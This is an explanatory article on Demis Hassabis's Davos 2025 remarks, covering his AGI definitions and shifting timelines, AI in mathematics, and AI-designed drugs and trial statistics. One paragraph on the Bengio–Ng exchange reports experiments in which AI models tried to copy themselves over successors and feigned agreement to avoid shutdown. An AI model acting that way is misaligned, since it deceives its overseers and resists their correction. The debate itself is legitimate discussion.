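# Demis Hassabis at Davos in January 2025: his AGI forecast and his claims for AI in science

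## Hassabis, the Nobel Prize and the AI debate in January 2025

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial-intelligence researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 and ran it, first independently and then as part of Google, until August 2026. In January 2025, three months after winning a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of government and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He discussed how far off human-level AI was, the hype surrounding it, and the medicines that one of his companies was designing with AI. People have often quoted these remarks since then, sometimes with the wrong date or place.

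Hassabis designed video games as a teenager and later took a doctorate in neuroscience. DeepMind's early work drew on both, borrowing ideas from brain research and testing programs on games. It relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world at the board game Go. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, presented the merger to employees as a way to build more capable systems faster and more safely. Hassabis had already founded a second Alphabet company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to turn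 DeepMind's biology research into drugs.

Hassabis received the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 chemistry prize jointly to Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper, and the other half to David Baker, an American biochemist who designs new proteins by computer. Short accounts tend to omit Baker. For example, Ranger (2025), in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, names only Hassabis and Jumper as sharing the prize.

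Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind, the post he held at Davos. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis was becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory day to day and developing Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, so nobody now has the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Jumper had already left for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

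### What Hassabis means by AGI

DeepMind's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed meaning, but Hassabis defines it fairly strictly. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he described AGI as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He wanted consistent performance across every kind of mental task, and complained that the models of the day were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. He also wanted invention. Playing Go like a champion does not meet his standard, but being able to invent Go might, as might being able to arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

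Asked at Davos why machines should be measured against people, Hassabis gave two reasons, recorded in Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *Folding Science* (2025). The first is that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, though probably not the only possible design. The second draws on the work of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who showed that a simple idealised machine can in theory carry out any computation. Hassabis said the brain is probably a machine of that type, so a system that reproduced the whole range of human thought could in theory carry out any computation too. This second argument is weaker, because an ordinary laptop, given enough memory, is also universal in Turing's sense, and nobody calls it intelligent. People are a useful yardstick because of the range of things they actually learn to do.

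A looser definition brings the date forward, sometimes by years. In January 2026 Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had by then said that the world was already beginning to slip past human-level AGI. The two men were looking at much the same models. They may have disagreed about how good those models were, but much of the gap must come from how each defines AGI. A system that writes software better than most programmers but has never had a scientific idea of its own would qualify by a generous standard, but not by Hassabis's, which it would not meet until it had every missing ability.

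Journalists often swap one definition of AGI for another without noticing. Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) linked his Davos remarks to a benchmark at which algorithms would surpass humans on "most tasks". That test is harder than his because a system must do better than people, not just match them, but easier because it could fail completely at some tasks and still pass.

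### The debate that week

Alison Snyder, the journalist who moderated Hassabis's session, told him that some technology leaders had shortened their AGI timelines within the past eight weeks. Recent announcements supported her point. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning model", which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored far higher than earlier models on difficult mathematics and programming tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January, as the Forum opened, and let anyone download it. Google released a new version of its own reasoning model a day later.

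These models arrived during a debate about whether AI progress was levelling off. In *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, an interview for the news site Semafor, Hassabis told Albergotti (2025) that pre-training no longer yielded gains as easily as it once had, partly because developers were running short of fresh data. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Hassabis still thought it worth heavy investment, but attention had moved to the training that follows and to giving a finished model more computing time to think, each of which could be scaled up separately. Progress could therefore seem to have levelled off to someone who watched only pre-training, even though reasoning models had suddenly improved.

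On 21 January, the day of Hassabis's session, President Trump announced Stargate in Washington, a private plan led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure for AI. In *6 Key AI Conversations from Davos 2025*, McKay (2025) counted Stargate, DeepSeek's models and the rivalry with China among the things that influenced discussions in Davos.

The boldest forecast of the week from the head of a major laboratory came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and people often quote it without its qualifications. Digital Watch's *Technology in the World* (2025) records him saying on a panel on 23 January that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He called this his guess and said he was "still not certain of it". His confidence had grown over the previous three to six months because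 models were starting to match PhD students in areas such as mathematics, programming and biology. This progress followed a longer trend, which he and his co-founders had helped to document, of models improving steadily as developers put more computing power into them.

Amodei did not expect such systems to transform everything at once, because physical experiments, the time it takes to put a technology to use, and the law would hold them back. Even so, he guessed that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five or ten years. During the same week he gave CNBC a slightly different date, the "next two or three years", which Browne (2025) quoted in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*. From January 2025, that runs to early 2028. He and Hassabis were not forecasting the same event, because the two "almosts" in Amodei's standard leave room for things the machine cannot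 do.

Others at Davos expected AGI to take longer. McKay reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that a new kind of AI design would emerge within three to five years and might overcome the limits of current systems. LeCun therefore did not expect the existing approach to reach AGI through larger systems alone.

The Forum held a separate panel on AGI on 22 January, without Hassabis. *AGI at Davos*, a trade-press account from RCR Wireless News, reports that the speakers tried and failed to agree on a definition before they went on stage. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubted there would be any such thing as AGI. He expected a widening range of models with different levels of ability, and no single moment when AGI arrived.

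The sharpest exchange was between Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. Ng, who regards AI as a tool, said people's ability to control it was improving every year. He compared it to aviation: "Sometimes something bad happens, and we fix it." Bengio called several of Ng's points "deadly wrong". He cited experiments in which models had tried to copy themselves over their successors, or had pretended to agree with users to avoid being shut down, although nobody had programmed them to. He argued that nobody knows how to control a machine as smart as a person, and that the industry was building such machines on the assumption that somebody would find out in time. Ng replied that models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deceit, and that once researchers can make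 a model show such behaviour, they can stop it.

Ng and Bengio disagreed about whether engineers can keep learning from failures, not really about what the experiments had found. Ng's comparison with aircraft works as long as people can investigate and repair the fault after each accident. Bengio worried about a system capable enough to hide the fault or resist the repair, and the safety record of aircraft offers little evidence about such a system. The audience was also divided when asked whether AI development should slow down.

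### The records of what Hassabis said

The four main records of Hassabis's remarks from that week vary in quality, and at least one did not come from Davos.

The fullest record is the transcript of "Folding Science", a half-hour session on the morning of 21 January that Hassabis shared with Ardem Patapoutian, a neuroscientist at Scripps Research who won a Nobel Prize in 2021 for work on the sense of touch. Digital Watch, which covers digital policy, published the text, and speech-recognition software plainly produced it. Some errors are harmless, such as "Lisa Doll" for Lee Sedol and "Shane Legge" for DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, but others change the meaning. Hassabis seems to say "I still think people understand how revolutionary" AI will be while arguing that people underrate it; he almost certainly said that he did not think they understood. Another garbled sentence could be read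 as a claim that he helped to coin the term AGI. The usual account credits Legg, who suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

The summaries that Digital Watch prints above its transcripts need even more caution. The summary of the AGI panel in Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Ng as the head of a company called "Grok and Ring". He founded DeepLearning.AI, as stated correctly in a World Economic Forum (2025) photo caption. Quotations published at the time by Bloomberg and Ranger, however, provide a good check on the most important passages of the "Folding Science" transcript. Both quote the remarks on drug trials, and Bloomberg also quotes those on AGI. All these quotations match the transcript apart from a word or two.

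Albergotti's interview appeared on 24 January, "edited for length and clarity". Albergotti does not state where he and Hassabis met, though it is often described as a Davos interview. Hassabis mentions a "thinking model" that Google had released the day before. If he meant the one released on 21 January, they spoke on the 22nd, which is consistent with a meeting in Davos but does not prove it. The edited text still contains errors. "Inference-time compute", the technical name for letting a model think longer, appears as "influenced time-compute". GNoME, a DeepMind project that searches for new materials, appears as "our known project", and the journal that published it is given as *Science* instead of *Nature*. The interview is therefore a good source for Hassabis's views, but not for his exact technical wording.

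His remarks to the Financial Times are the weakest evidence of the four, because they circulate mostly at second or third hand. Human Progress, a website that collects good news, reprinted a passage from the business site Quartz, which quoted what Hassabis had told the newspaper that Tuesday, 21 January. In the quotation, he lists cancer, heart disease and neurodegeneration as areas of work and expects that by the end of the year "we'll have our first drug". The mention of a clinical trial is Quartz's wording. On stage the same day he had spoken more carefully, hoping for "some" AI-designed drugs in trials. Where the two versions differ, the stage remarks are more reliable.

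The fourth record is Hassabis's interview with Kantrowitz, who runs the newsletter and podcast Big Technology. Kantrowitz published it on 23 January, during the Forum, but recorded it at Google DeepMind's offices in London. Hassabis's estimate in the interview that AGI was "probably three to five years away" was therefore not made at Davos. The written version is lightly edited and mostly for subscribers, but anyone can check its wording against the public recording.

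Neither Bloomberg nor CNBC adds another interview with Hassabis from Davos. Bloomberg's story reports on the "Folding Science" session. CNBC spoke to Amodei in Davos, but its widely shared story in which Hassabis expects AGI in five to ten years dates from March 2025, as Browne's article shows.

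## The AGI forecast and how it changed, January 2025 to late 2026

Near the end of the "Folding Science" session, Snyder asked Hassabis why he still thought AGI needed new breakthroughs when other technology leaders had just brought their forecasts forward. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he answered that the hype had "run away with itself". He called AI "over-hyped in the near term" but "still under-appreciated in the medium to long term".

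He gave two timescales in that answer. The "five, 10-year timescale" was for AI's effects on the world, which he thought few people understood. For AGI itself, he suspected that one or two big breakthroughs were missing and would take "more of a five-year timescale", or until about the start of 2030. He also allowed that nothing might be missing, in which case scaling (using more computing power and data without a new kind of method) would be enough.

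Press reports merged Hassabis's timelines for AGI's arrival and AI's effects. According to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO* (2025), for example, he believed that AGI "could come in five to 10 years", after a couple of major breakthroughs. This applied the range for AI's effects to AGI's arrival, extended the latest arrival date to 2035, and omitted his remark that AGI might need no breakthrough.

His interview with Kantrowitz, published the same week, supports the earlier date. Hassabis first said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". When Kantrowitz asked if that meant a couple of years, Hassabis said three to five, which would mean 2028 to 2030. So in January 2025 he seems to have expected AGI around 2030 or a little sooner.

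### The missing abilities

Hassabis told the Davos audience that AI still lacked something in reasoning and planning, and that nobody really understood how to give it full creativity. Speaking to Kantrowitz, he also mentioned long-term memory and "hierarchical planning", which means dividing a distant goal into stages and each stage into steps. He gave an everyday example in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview recorded at Davos a year later. He said people quite easily plan to spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years' time, while AI systems could plan only over short periods.

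In March 2025 he emphasized the physical world more. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* quotes him on "world models", which capture how things around us behave. DeepMind's programs could already plan well within the fixed rules of Go. The difficulty was combining that kind of planning with a world model, so that a system could work out the consequences of its actions in a real kitchen or factory.

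By January 2026, Hassabis had changed the list. He now spoke of "long-term" reasoning, presumably because reasoning models had become much better at shorter problems, and he put continual learning first. A language model learns while its developers train it and then stays fixed. It can look up a fact on the internet, but it won't remember that fact in the next conversation unless other software stores it. He pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing programs had kept learning, but games are far simpler than the real world.

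He also told Kantrowitz that an AGI would need physical intelligence, including an athlete's control of the body. A year earlier at Davos, he had thought that a system could apparently become intelligent from text and video alone, without acting in the world. The two views are in slight tension but compatible, since a machine might understand the world by watching it and still be unable to catch a ball. A definition that includes robotics is harder to meet than one limited to mental tasks, which may help explain why his forecasts in January 2026 were among his longest.

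### Relativity, Go and the edge of knowledge

At Davos Hassabis used the same two tests of invention as in his interview with Kantrowitz, which were whether an AI could arrive at general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) and whether it could invent Go. He thought no existing system came anywhere close.

The relativity question later became known as the "Einstein test", though accounts of it differ. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, written for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, 程 (2026) says that a system with only the science from before 1901 must produce the papers Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala gives a cut-off of 1911 and says the system must produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 version gives the system much more help, because by then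 Einstein had published special relativity and worked out that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is the starting point of general relativity.

Either version would be difficult to run. Developers would have to train a model only on old texts, which amount to far less than modern models learn from, and any later material that slipped in could give away the answer. Passing would also demonstrate only one brilliant feat, whereas Hassabis's definition of AGI requires a full range of abilities. To test that range, he has suggested a battery of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks and an examination by leading experts, according to *Timeline for AGI* (2025), a summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

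Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because people such as Einstein and Mozart had done these things with ordinary human brains. That is true of each ability separately, but no single person has had them all, so Hassabis is asking for a machine that combines the abilities of humanity's best.

At Davos he also described how AI might make discoveries without human-like creativity. A system would first map what people already know and identify the "leaf nodes" (a computer science term for the ends of a branching diagram), where that knowledge stops. It would then search outward from there, trying possibilities that nobody had explored.

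His example was AlphaGo. A neural network picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program played out the most promising lines. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played what professional commentators at first took for a mistake. It proved to be a strong move that human players had not discovered in centuries of play.

Go makes this kind of search much easier than science does. The rules define every legal move, and the final position shows who has won. A new hypothesis about the brain can't be scored that way, and checking it may take years of laboratory work. Hassabis claimed only that the method could extend to "some areas of science, at least". DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which he mentioned to Kantrowitz in 2026, works in one of those areas. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test that somebody must be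 able to write scores the results, and the best versions go on to the next round.

### Forecasts and fundraising

At Davos, Hassabis also suggested that people who expected AGI "this year, next year" might have "slight ulterior motives", such as "raising a lot of money", but he named nobody. He later told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He thought it reasonable to ask why a company that expected AGI soon would bother with advertising, which OpenAI was then planning to introduce in ChatGPT. At Stanford University in May 2026, he again suggested that such people might have ulterior motives, and added that some of his peers were "way too certain" (McDowell, 2026).

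OpenAI and Anthropic certainly had an incentive to forecast that AGI was close. Both depended on outside investors in January 2025, and investment in either company looked more valuable to people who believed the forecast. But that incentive is little evidence that their forecasts were wrong. Amodei, for instance, had given technical reasons for his, which can be judged on their merits regardless of what he stood to gain.

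Hassabis has incentives too. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, but Isomorphic Labs has also raised money from outside investors. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), puts its total outside capital at about $2.7 billion, including a $2.1 billion round in May 2026. That month Hassabis closed a Google event by saying that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a new era brought about by AGI.

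The charge still fits him less well than it fits his rivals. The return for Isomorphic's investors depends much more on whether its drugs work than on when AGI arrives, and even his shortest forecast is longer than those he criticised. But he also has an interest in being cautious, because a lab with a rich parent company can benefit when investors doubt its rivals' promises.

### The later forecasts in calendar years

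When converted into calendar years, Hassabis's AGI forecasts are less tidy than the steady countdown some press accounts describe. According to 程, Hassabis long said AGI was five to ten years away, shortened this to three to five years at the start of 2026, and then to two to three in October.

| When and where he spoke | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, London | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
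| January 2025, Davos | About five years for any missing breakthroughs | About 2030 |
| March 2025, London | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025, Fridman interview | 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026, interview | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
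| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's March 2025 forecast was less definite than the headlines suggested. Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"* dates the briefing to 17 March and quotes him as saying that many capabilities would "come to the forefront" in that period and that "we will move toward the stage we call AGI". The headline may still reflect what he meant, but in the quoted remarks he predicts progress toward AGI without saying that it will be reached in that period.

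The two forecasts from January 2026 do not fit together. In *The Day After AGI* (2026), Digital Watch's transcript of a session with Amodei on 20 January, the moderator reminded Hassabis of his 50% estimate and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the same half-hour he referred to "my timelines of like five to 10 years away". Five years from that day was January 2031, so an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half the probability before the five-to-ten-year range begins. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported both figures without noting the inconsistency. Hassabis also gave Kantrowitz the longer range that week, so it was not a slip. "Five to ten years" is probably a loose phrase he uses when urging people to prepare, and the 50% estimate is the better guide to what he believed.

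His AGI forecast moved earlier during the spring. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. The Stanford transcript from that week records his forecast as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", an obvious mishearing of "2030". 澎湃新闻 reported this as three to five years, plus or minus one year, which counts the margin twice.

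His forecast had changed little by late summer. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him in an interview with the computer scientist Wendy Hall as saying "around four or five years... so around 2030", again with 50% odds. An earlier issue is headlined *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, but none of its quotations from him contains that range.

The range of two to three years comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile in October. Kanchwala paraphrases the range and quotes Hassabis only as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The report gives no probability for the range, so it is hard to compare with his earlier estimates. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 could also say, without having changed his mind, that it may well arrive in 2029.

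How far his forecast moved therefore depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. Compared with the five to ten years he gave in January 2026, the middle of his range came forward by about four years, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Compared with the Stanford estimate, it moved by roughly one year. The three to five years he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025 has its middle at the start of 2029 and contains the whole of the October 2026 range, so since that interview he has narrowed his range without bringing AGI forward.

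Hassabis attributed his growing confidence in 2026 to the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He told Axios that agents were "really happening now", and he said at Stanford that several things he had thought "a bit further out" had already arrived. This is some evidence against his Davos remark about near-term hype, at least for agents.

Hassabis's account of what is missing has changed much less. In January 2025 he spoke of one or two further breakthroughs. According to The AI Corner, he still expected one or two in the summer of 2026, on the scale of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. This is a weak point in his forecast, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come, and researchers have worked on hierarchical planning since at least the early 1990s. He would presumably answer that scaling might be enough,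 and that far more people and money are now devoted to these problems than before.

AI could also speed up the search for the missing pieces. At Davos in 2026, Amodei said that he and Hassabis gave different dates because they disagreed about how quickly AI systems could take over the programming and research that produce the next generation of AI. Hassabis expected this to work in programming and mathematics, but he was unsure whether it could work without people in fields where answers are slow to check and experiments need physical equipment.

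### Mathematics as a test

One of Hassabis's Davos predictions was for 2025 itself. He thought AI could perhaps solve a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, though it could not yet propose a new one. He thought AI was "very close to some big breakthroughs" in solving conjectures and that "we'll see that this year".

The results of 2025 were impressive but fell a little short of this. In May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had improved on a 1969 method for multiplying certain grids of numbers. In July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but the people who set the problems already knew the answers. In October, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left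 open by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found solutions that other people had already published, and Hassabis called the announcement "embarrassing".

AI systems soon did solve Erdős problems, and during 2026 they settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Hassabis was right about where the breakthroughs would come, though he expected them perhaps a year too early. If anything, he underestimated how large they would be.

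Hassabis explained in January 2026 why AI was advancing faster in mathematics than in other sciences. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. A prediction about a new chemical compound may need to be tested in a laboratory. For the same reason, success in mathematics is limited evidence that AI will soon make similar progress in biology or physics.

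Hassabis did not consider the early results to be invention. "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve," he told Kantrowitz that month, because this was still far from what someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan could do. Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, filled notebooks with remarkable formulas that nobody had asked for. Hassabis made the comparison before the largest results of 2026, but his objection also applies to them, because people had posed the questions, often many decades earlier, and already knew they were important.

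The line between solving and inventing is less clear than Hassabis suggests. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by establishing much of a conjectured link between two areas of mathematics that had seemed unrelated, and the link mattered more to mathematicians than the theorem did. An AI system that found such a link while proving an old conjecture would have invented something, even though a person had chosen the problem. Whether the proofs of 2026 meet Hassabis's standard therefore depends on the ideas in them and on whether mathematicians go on to use those ideas elsewhere.

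## AI for science and the promised drug trials, January 2025 to late 2026

Hassabis spent much of the "Folding Science" session on biology, where he already had a result. He argued that the search takes most of the time in an experimental science, because researchers try one possibility after another in the laboratory until something works. If a computer did the searching, researchers would only have to check the answer in the laboratory. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he suggested that this could make the work 10 or 100 times faster and cheaper. He added that the laboratory check was still necessary, since a model's prediction is "not always correct".

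### From one protein to a virtual cell

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis described the output of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, as a picture of a static protein. Proteins in a living cell move and act on other molecules, so he presented AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, as the next step. It predicts how a protein fits together with another protein, with DNA or RNA, or with a small molecule such as a drug. The output is still static, but it shows drug designers where a compound would bind to the protein.

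Hassabis then wanted to model whole pathways, the chains of interactions through which a cell responds to a signal such as a hormone. His eventual "dream" was a virtual cell, a computer simulation of a whole living cell. A year later he told Garfinkle (2026), in *The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge*, that such a model should predict the effects of intervening in the cell and might be possible in ten years.

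Patapoutian, the neuroscientist who shared the Davos session, explained why biologists would want one. They usually take a protein out of the cell to study it, and so lose the information about where it was. A cell might make a lot of a protein but keep all of it at the tip of a neuron, and that location would suggest a very different job than the protein's abundance does.

The difficulty is getting enough data. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes roughly 200 million possible pairs of proteins, even before counting drugs, timing or position in the cell. Patapoutian asked Hassabis how he would get enough data when drug companies keep theirs secret. Hassabis said that Isomorphic could pay contract laboratories to fill the most important gaps and generate artificial data with slow but accurate physical simulations.

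### AlphaFold's training data

DeepMind had already used artificial data for AlphaFold 2. It started with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists have measured over some 50 years. Hassabis said its 150,000 or so structures were not enough, so DeepMind generated nearly a million predictions, selected the ones the system rated most accurate ("maybe 200,000, 300,000, 350,000 in the end"), and added them to the training data for the final version.

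The 2021 *Nature* paper by Jumper, Hassabis and colleagues confirms the method but not all the numbers. The team predicted structures for about 350,000 protein sequences, then filtered out the parts in which the system had little confidence. The paper mentions no larger set of nearly a million. Hassabis may have been remembering earlier experiments. His figure for the archive is about right for the period.

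Hassabis acknowledged that training a model on its own output can reinforce its mistakes. DeepMind reduced the risk by giving the new version less information than the old one had, so that it could not simply copy the earlier answers. It also kept real structures in the training data.

The best evidence that this worked comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams try to predict around 100 protein structures. Laboratories have measured these structures but not yet published them, so DeepMind could not have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's was 2.8 ångströms.

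### A billion years of PhD time

DeepMind predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all of those known to science. Hassabis said at Davos that this would have taken "like a billion years of PhD time", or five years per protein.

Five years per structure is a reasonable figure for Patapoutian's student days, 25 years earlier, but much too high now. Biologists add more than a thousand structures to the Protein Data Bank each month, while Hassabis said they add perhaps a few dozen. At five years each, 12,000 structures a year would require 60,000 people working full time. One reason for the faster pace is cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers photograph frozen proteins with a beam of electrons.

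The calculation also treats every prediction as equal to a measurement. In 2022 the European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the predictions, rated about 35% of them as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. Nobody would have measured all 200 million structures, because many of the proteins are closely related. The billion-year figure measures the size of the catalogue, not how much sooner any particular discovery will come.

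Patapoutian gave more informative examples from his own work on Piezo, a pressure-sensing protein that some mutations make too active. He said he could now use AlphaFold 3 to predict immediately how a mutation changes the protein's shape, while the experiment would have taken at least a year or two. Such predictions need checking, however. The institute and DeepMind warn users of their database that nobody has validated AlphaFold 2 for predicting the effects of mutations.

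His second example concerned pain. About ten years earlier, working with the drug company Novartis, he tested three million compounds in the laboratory without finding one that blocked his target protein. His group was now "starting to find them" by screening compounds on a computer against AlphaFold structures. This is good evidence that AlphaFold helps with the first step of drug discovery. A compound that blocks a protein in a dish still has to be made safe, reach the right tissue and relieve pain.

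### From target to drug in months or weeks

Hassabis's larger aim was to shorten the time between identifying a target, the molecule a drug is meant to act on, and having a drug ready for testing in people. At Davos, he asked why this could not fall from many years to "maybe months or weeks". That September, in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he would like to see it take months within "the next couple of years".

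Isomorphic Labs said in written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in 2026 that the industry takes an average of six years to identify a target and find a potential drug. This fits the stages Garfinkle lists. Screening compounds takes 12 to 18 months, improving the first promising ones takes about as long, and refining the best takes two to four years. Laboratory and animal safety tests add one to three years.

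Trials in people take longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry association, published average times and success rates based on trials from 2011 to 2020. The estimate below combines its figures with Isomorphic's average and assumes two years for the safety tests.

| Stage | Time now | Time if design takes three months | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a compound | 6 years | 3 months | |
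| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 2 years | 2 years | |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 (first test of whether it works) | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 (large trials) | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Total | 18.5 years | about 12.8 years | 7.9% |

About 69% of the time would remain, or 58% if the safety tests also fitted into those three months, as Hassabis's words at Davos imply. Going from three months to three weeks would save only another ten weeks. Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, was more hopeful when she spoke to Garfinkle. She thought AI might bring the average down to five years, mostly through faster discovery, but could not see it going much lower because of the human trials. Even five years would require trials much quicker than the recent average.

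Failure matters more than speed, since at these rates companies must put nearly 13 drugs into Phase 1 to get one approved. Hassabis expects better design to produce "clean" drugs that bind only to their target, and Patapoutian agreed that this could prevent much wasted spending on safety. But even if every drug passed Phase 1, only 15% would win approval at the current rates for the later stages.

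Most failures come in Phase 2, often because acting on the target does not help patients. Even a perfect model of how a drug binds to a protein cannot show that the protein was the right target. The case for optimism is that models that capture how proteins change shape around a drug might eventually predict its effects better too, which the blogger Philipp Dubach considers "plausible but unproven". Isomorphic's evidence to Parliament points to a different remedy. The company cites research showing that drugs are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials when human genetics supports the choice of target, and asks the government for better access to health data.

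### AI-designed drugs that reached patients first

Other companies had already cut the design stage to about a year. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma began a Phase 1 trial of DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. They dropped the drug after it did not meet their criteria in Phase 1.

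Insilico Medicine has the strongest published result for a drug designed with generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the compound. According to Garfinkle, the company had several drugs in trials in China by January 2026.

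Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the Phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred in 72% to 83% of patients on the drug and 71% of those on placebo, and liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

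The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. That is encouraging, because it normally declines in people with the disease. But a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% range for the difference that just includes zero, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A larger, longer trial is needed to determine whether the drug works.

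Rentosertib also shows how long drug development takes after a promising compound is found. Insilico has said it took about 18 months to go from the target to a compound ready for formal safety tests, which it announced in early 2021. The Phase 2a results came out more than four years later, with the largest trials still to come.

Jayatunga and colleagues reported in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024 that, across the industry, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. Both samples are small. The results suggest that AI makes safer or better-behaved molecules, but leave open whether it makes more effective ones.

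Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, went further, succeeding in Phase 3 in 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on the definition. No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by 17 November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026).

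### The promise of trials in 2025

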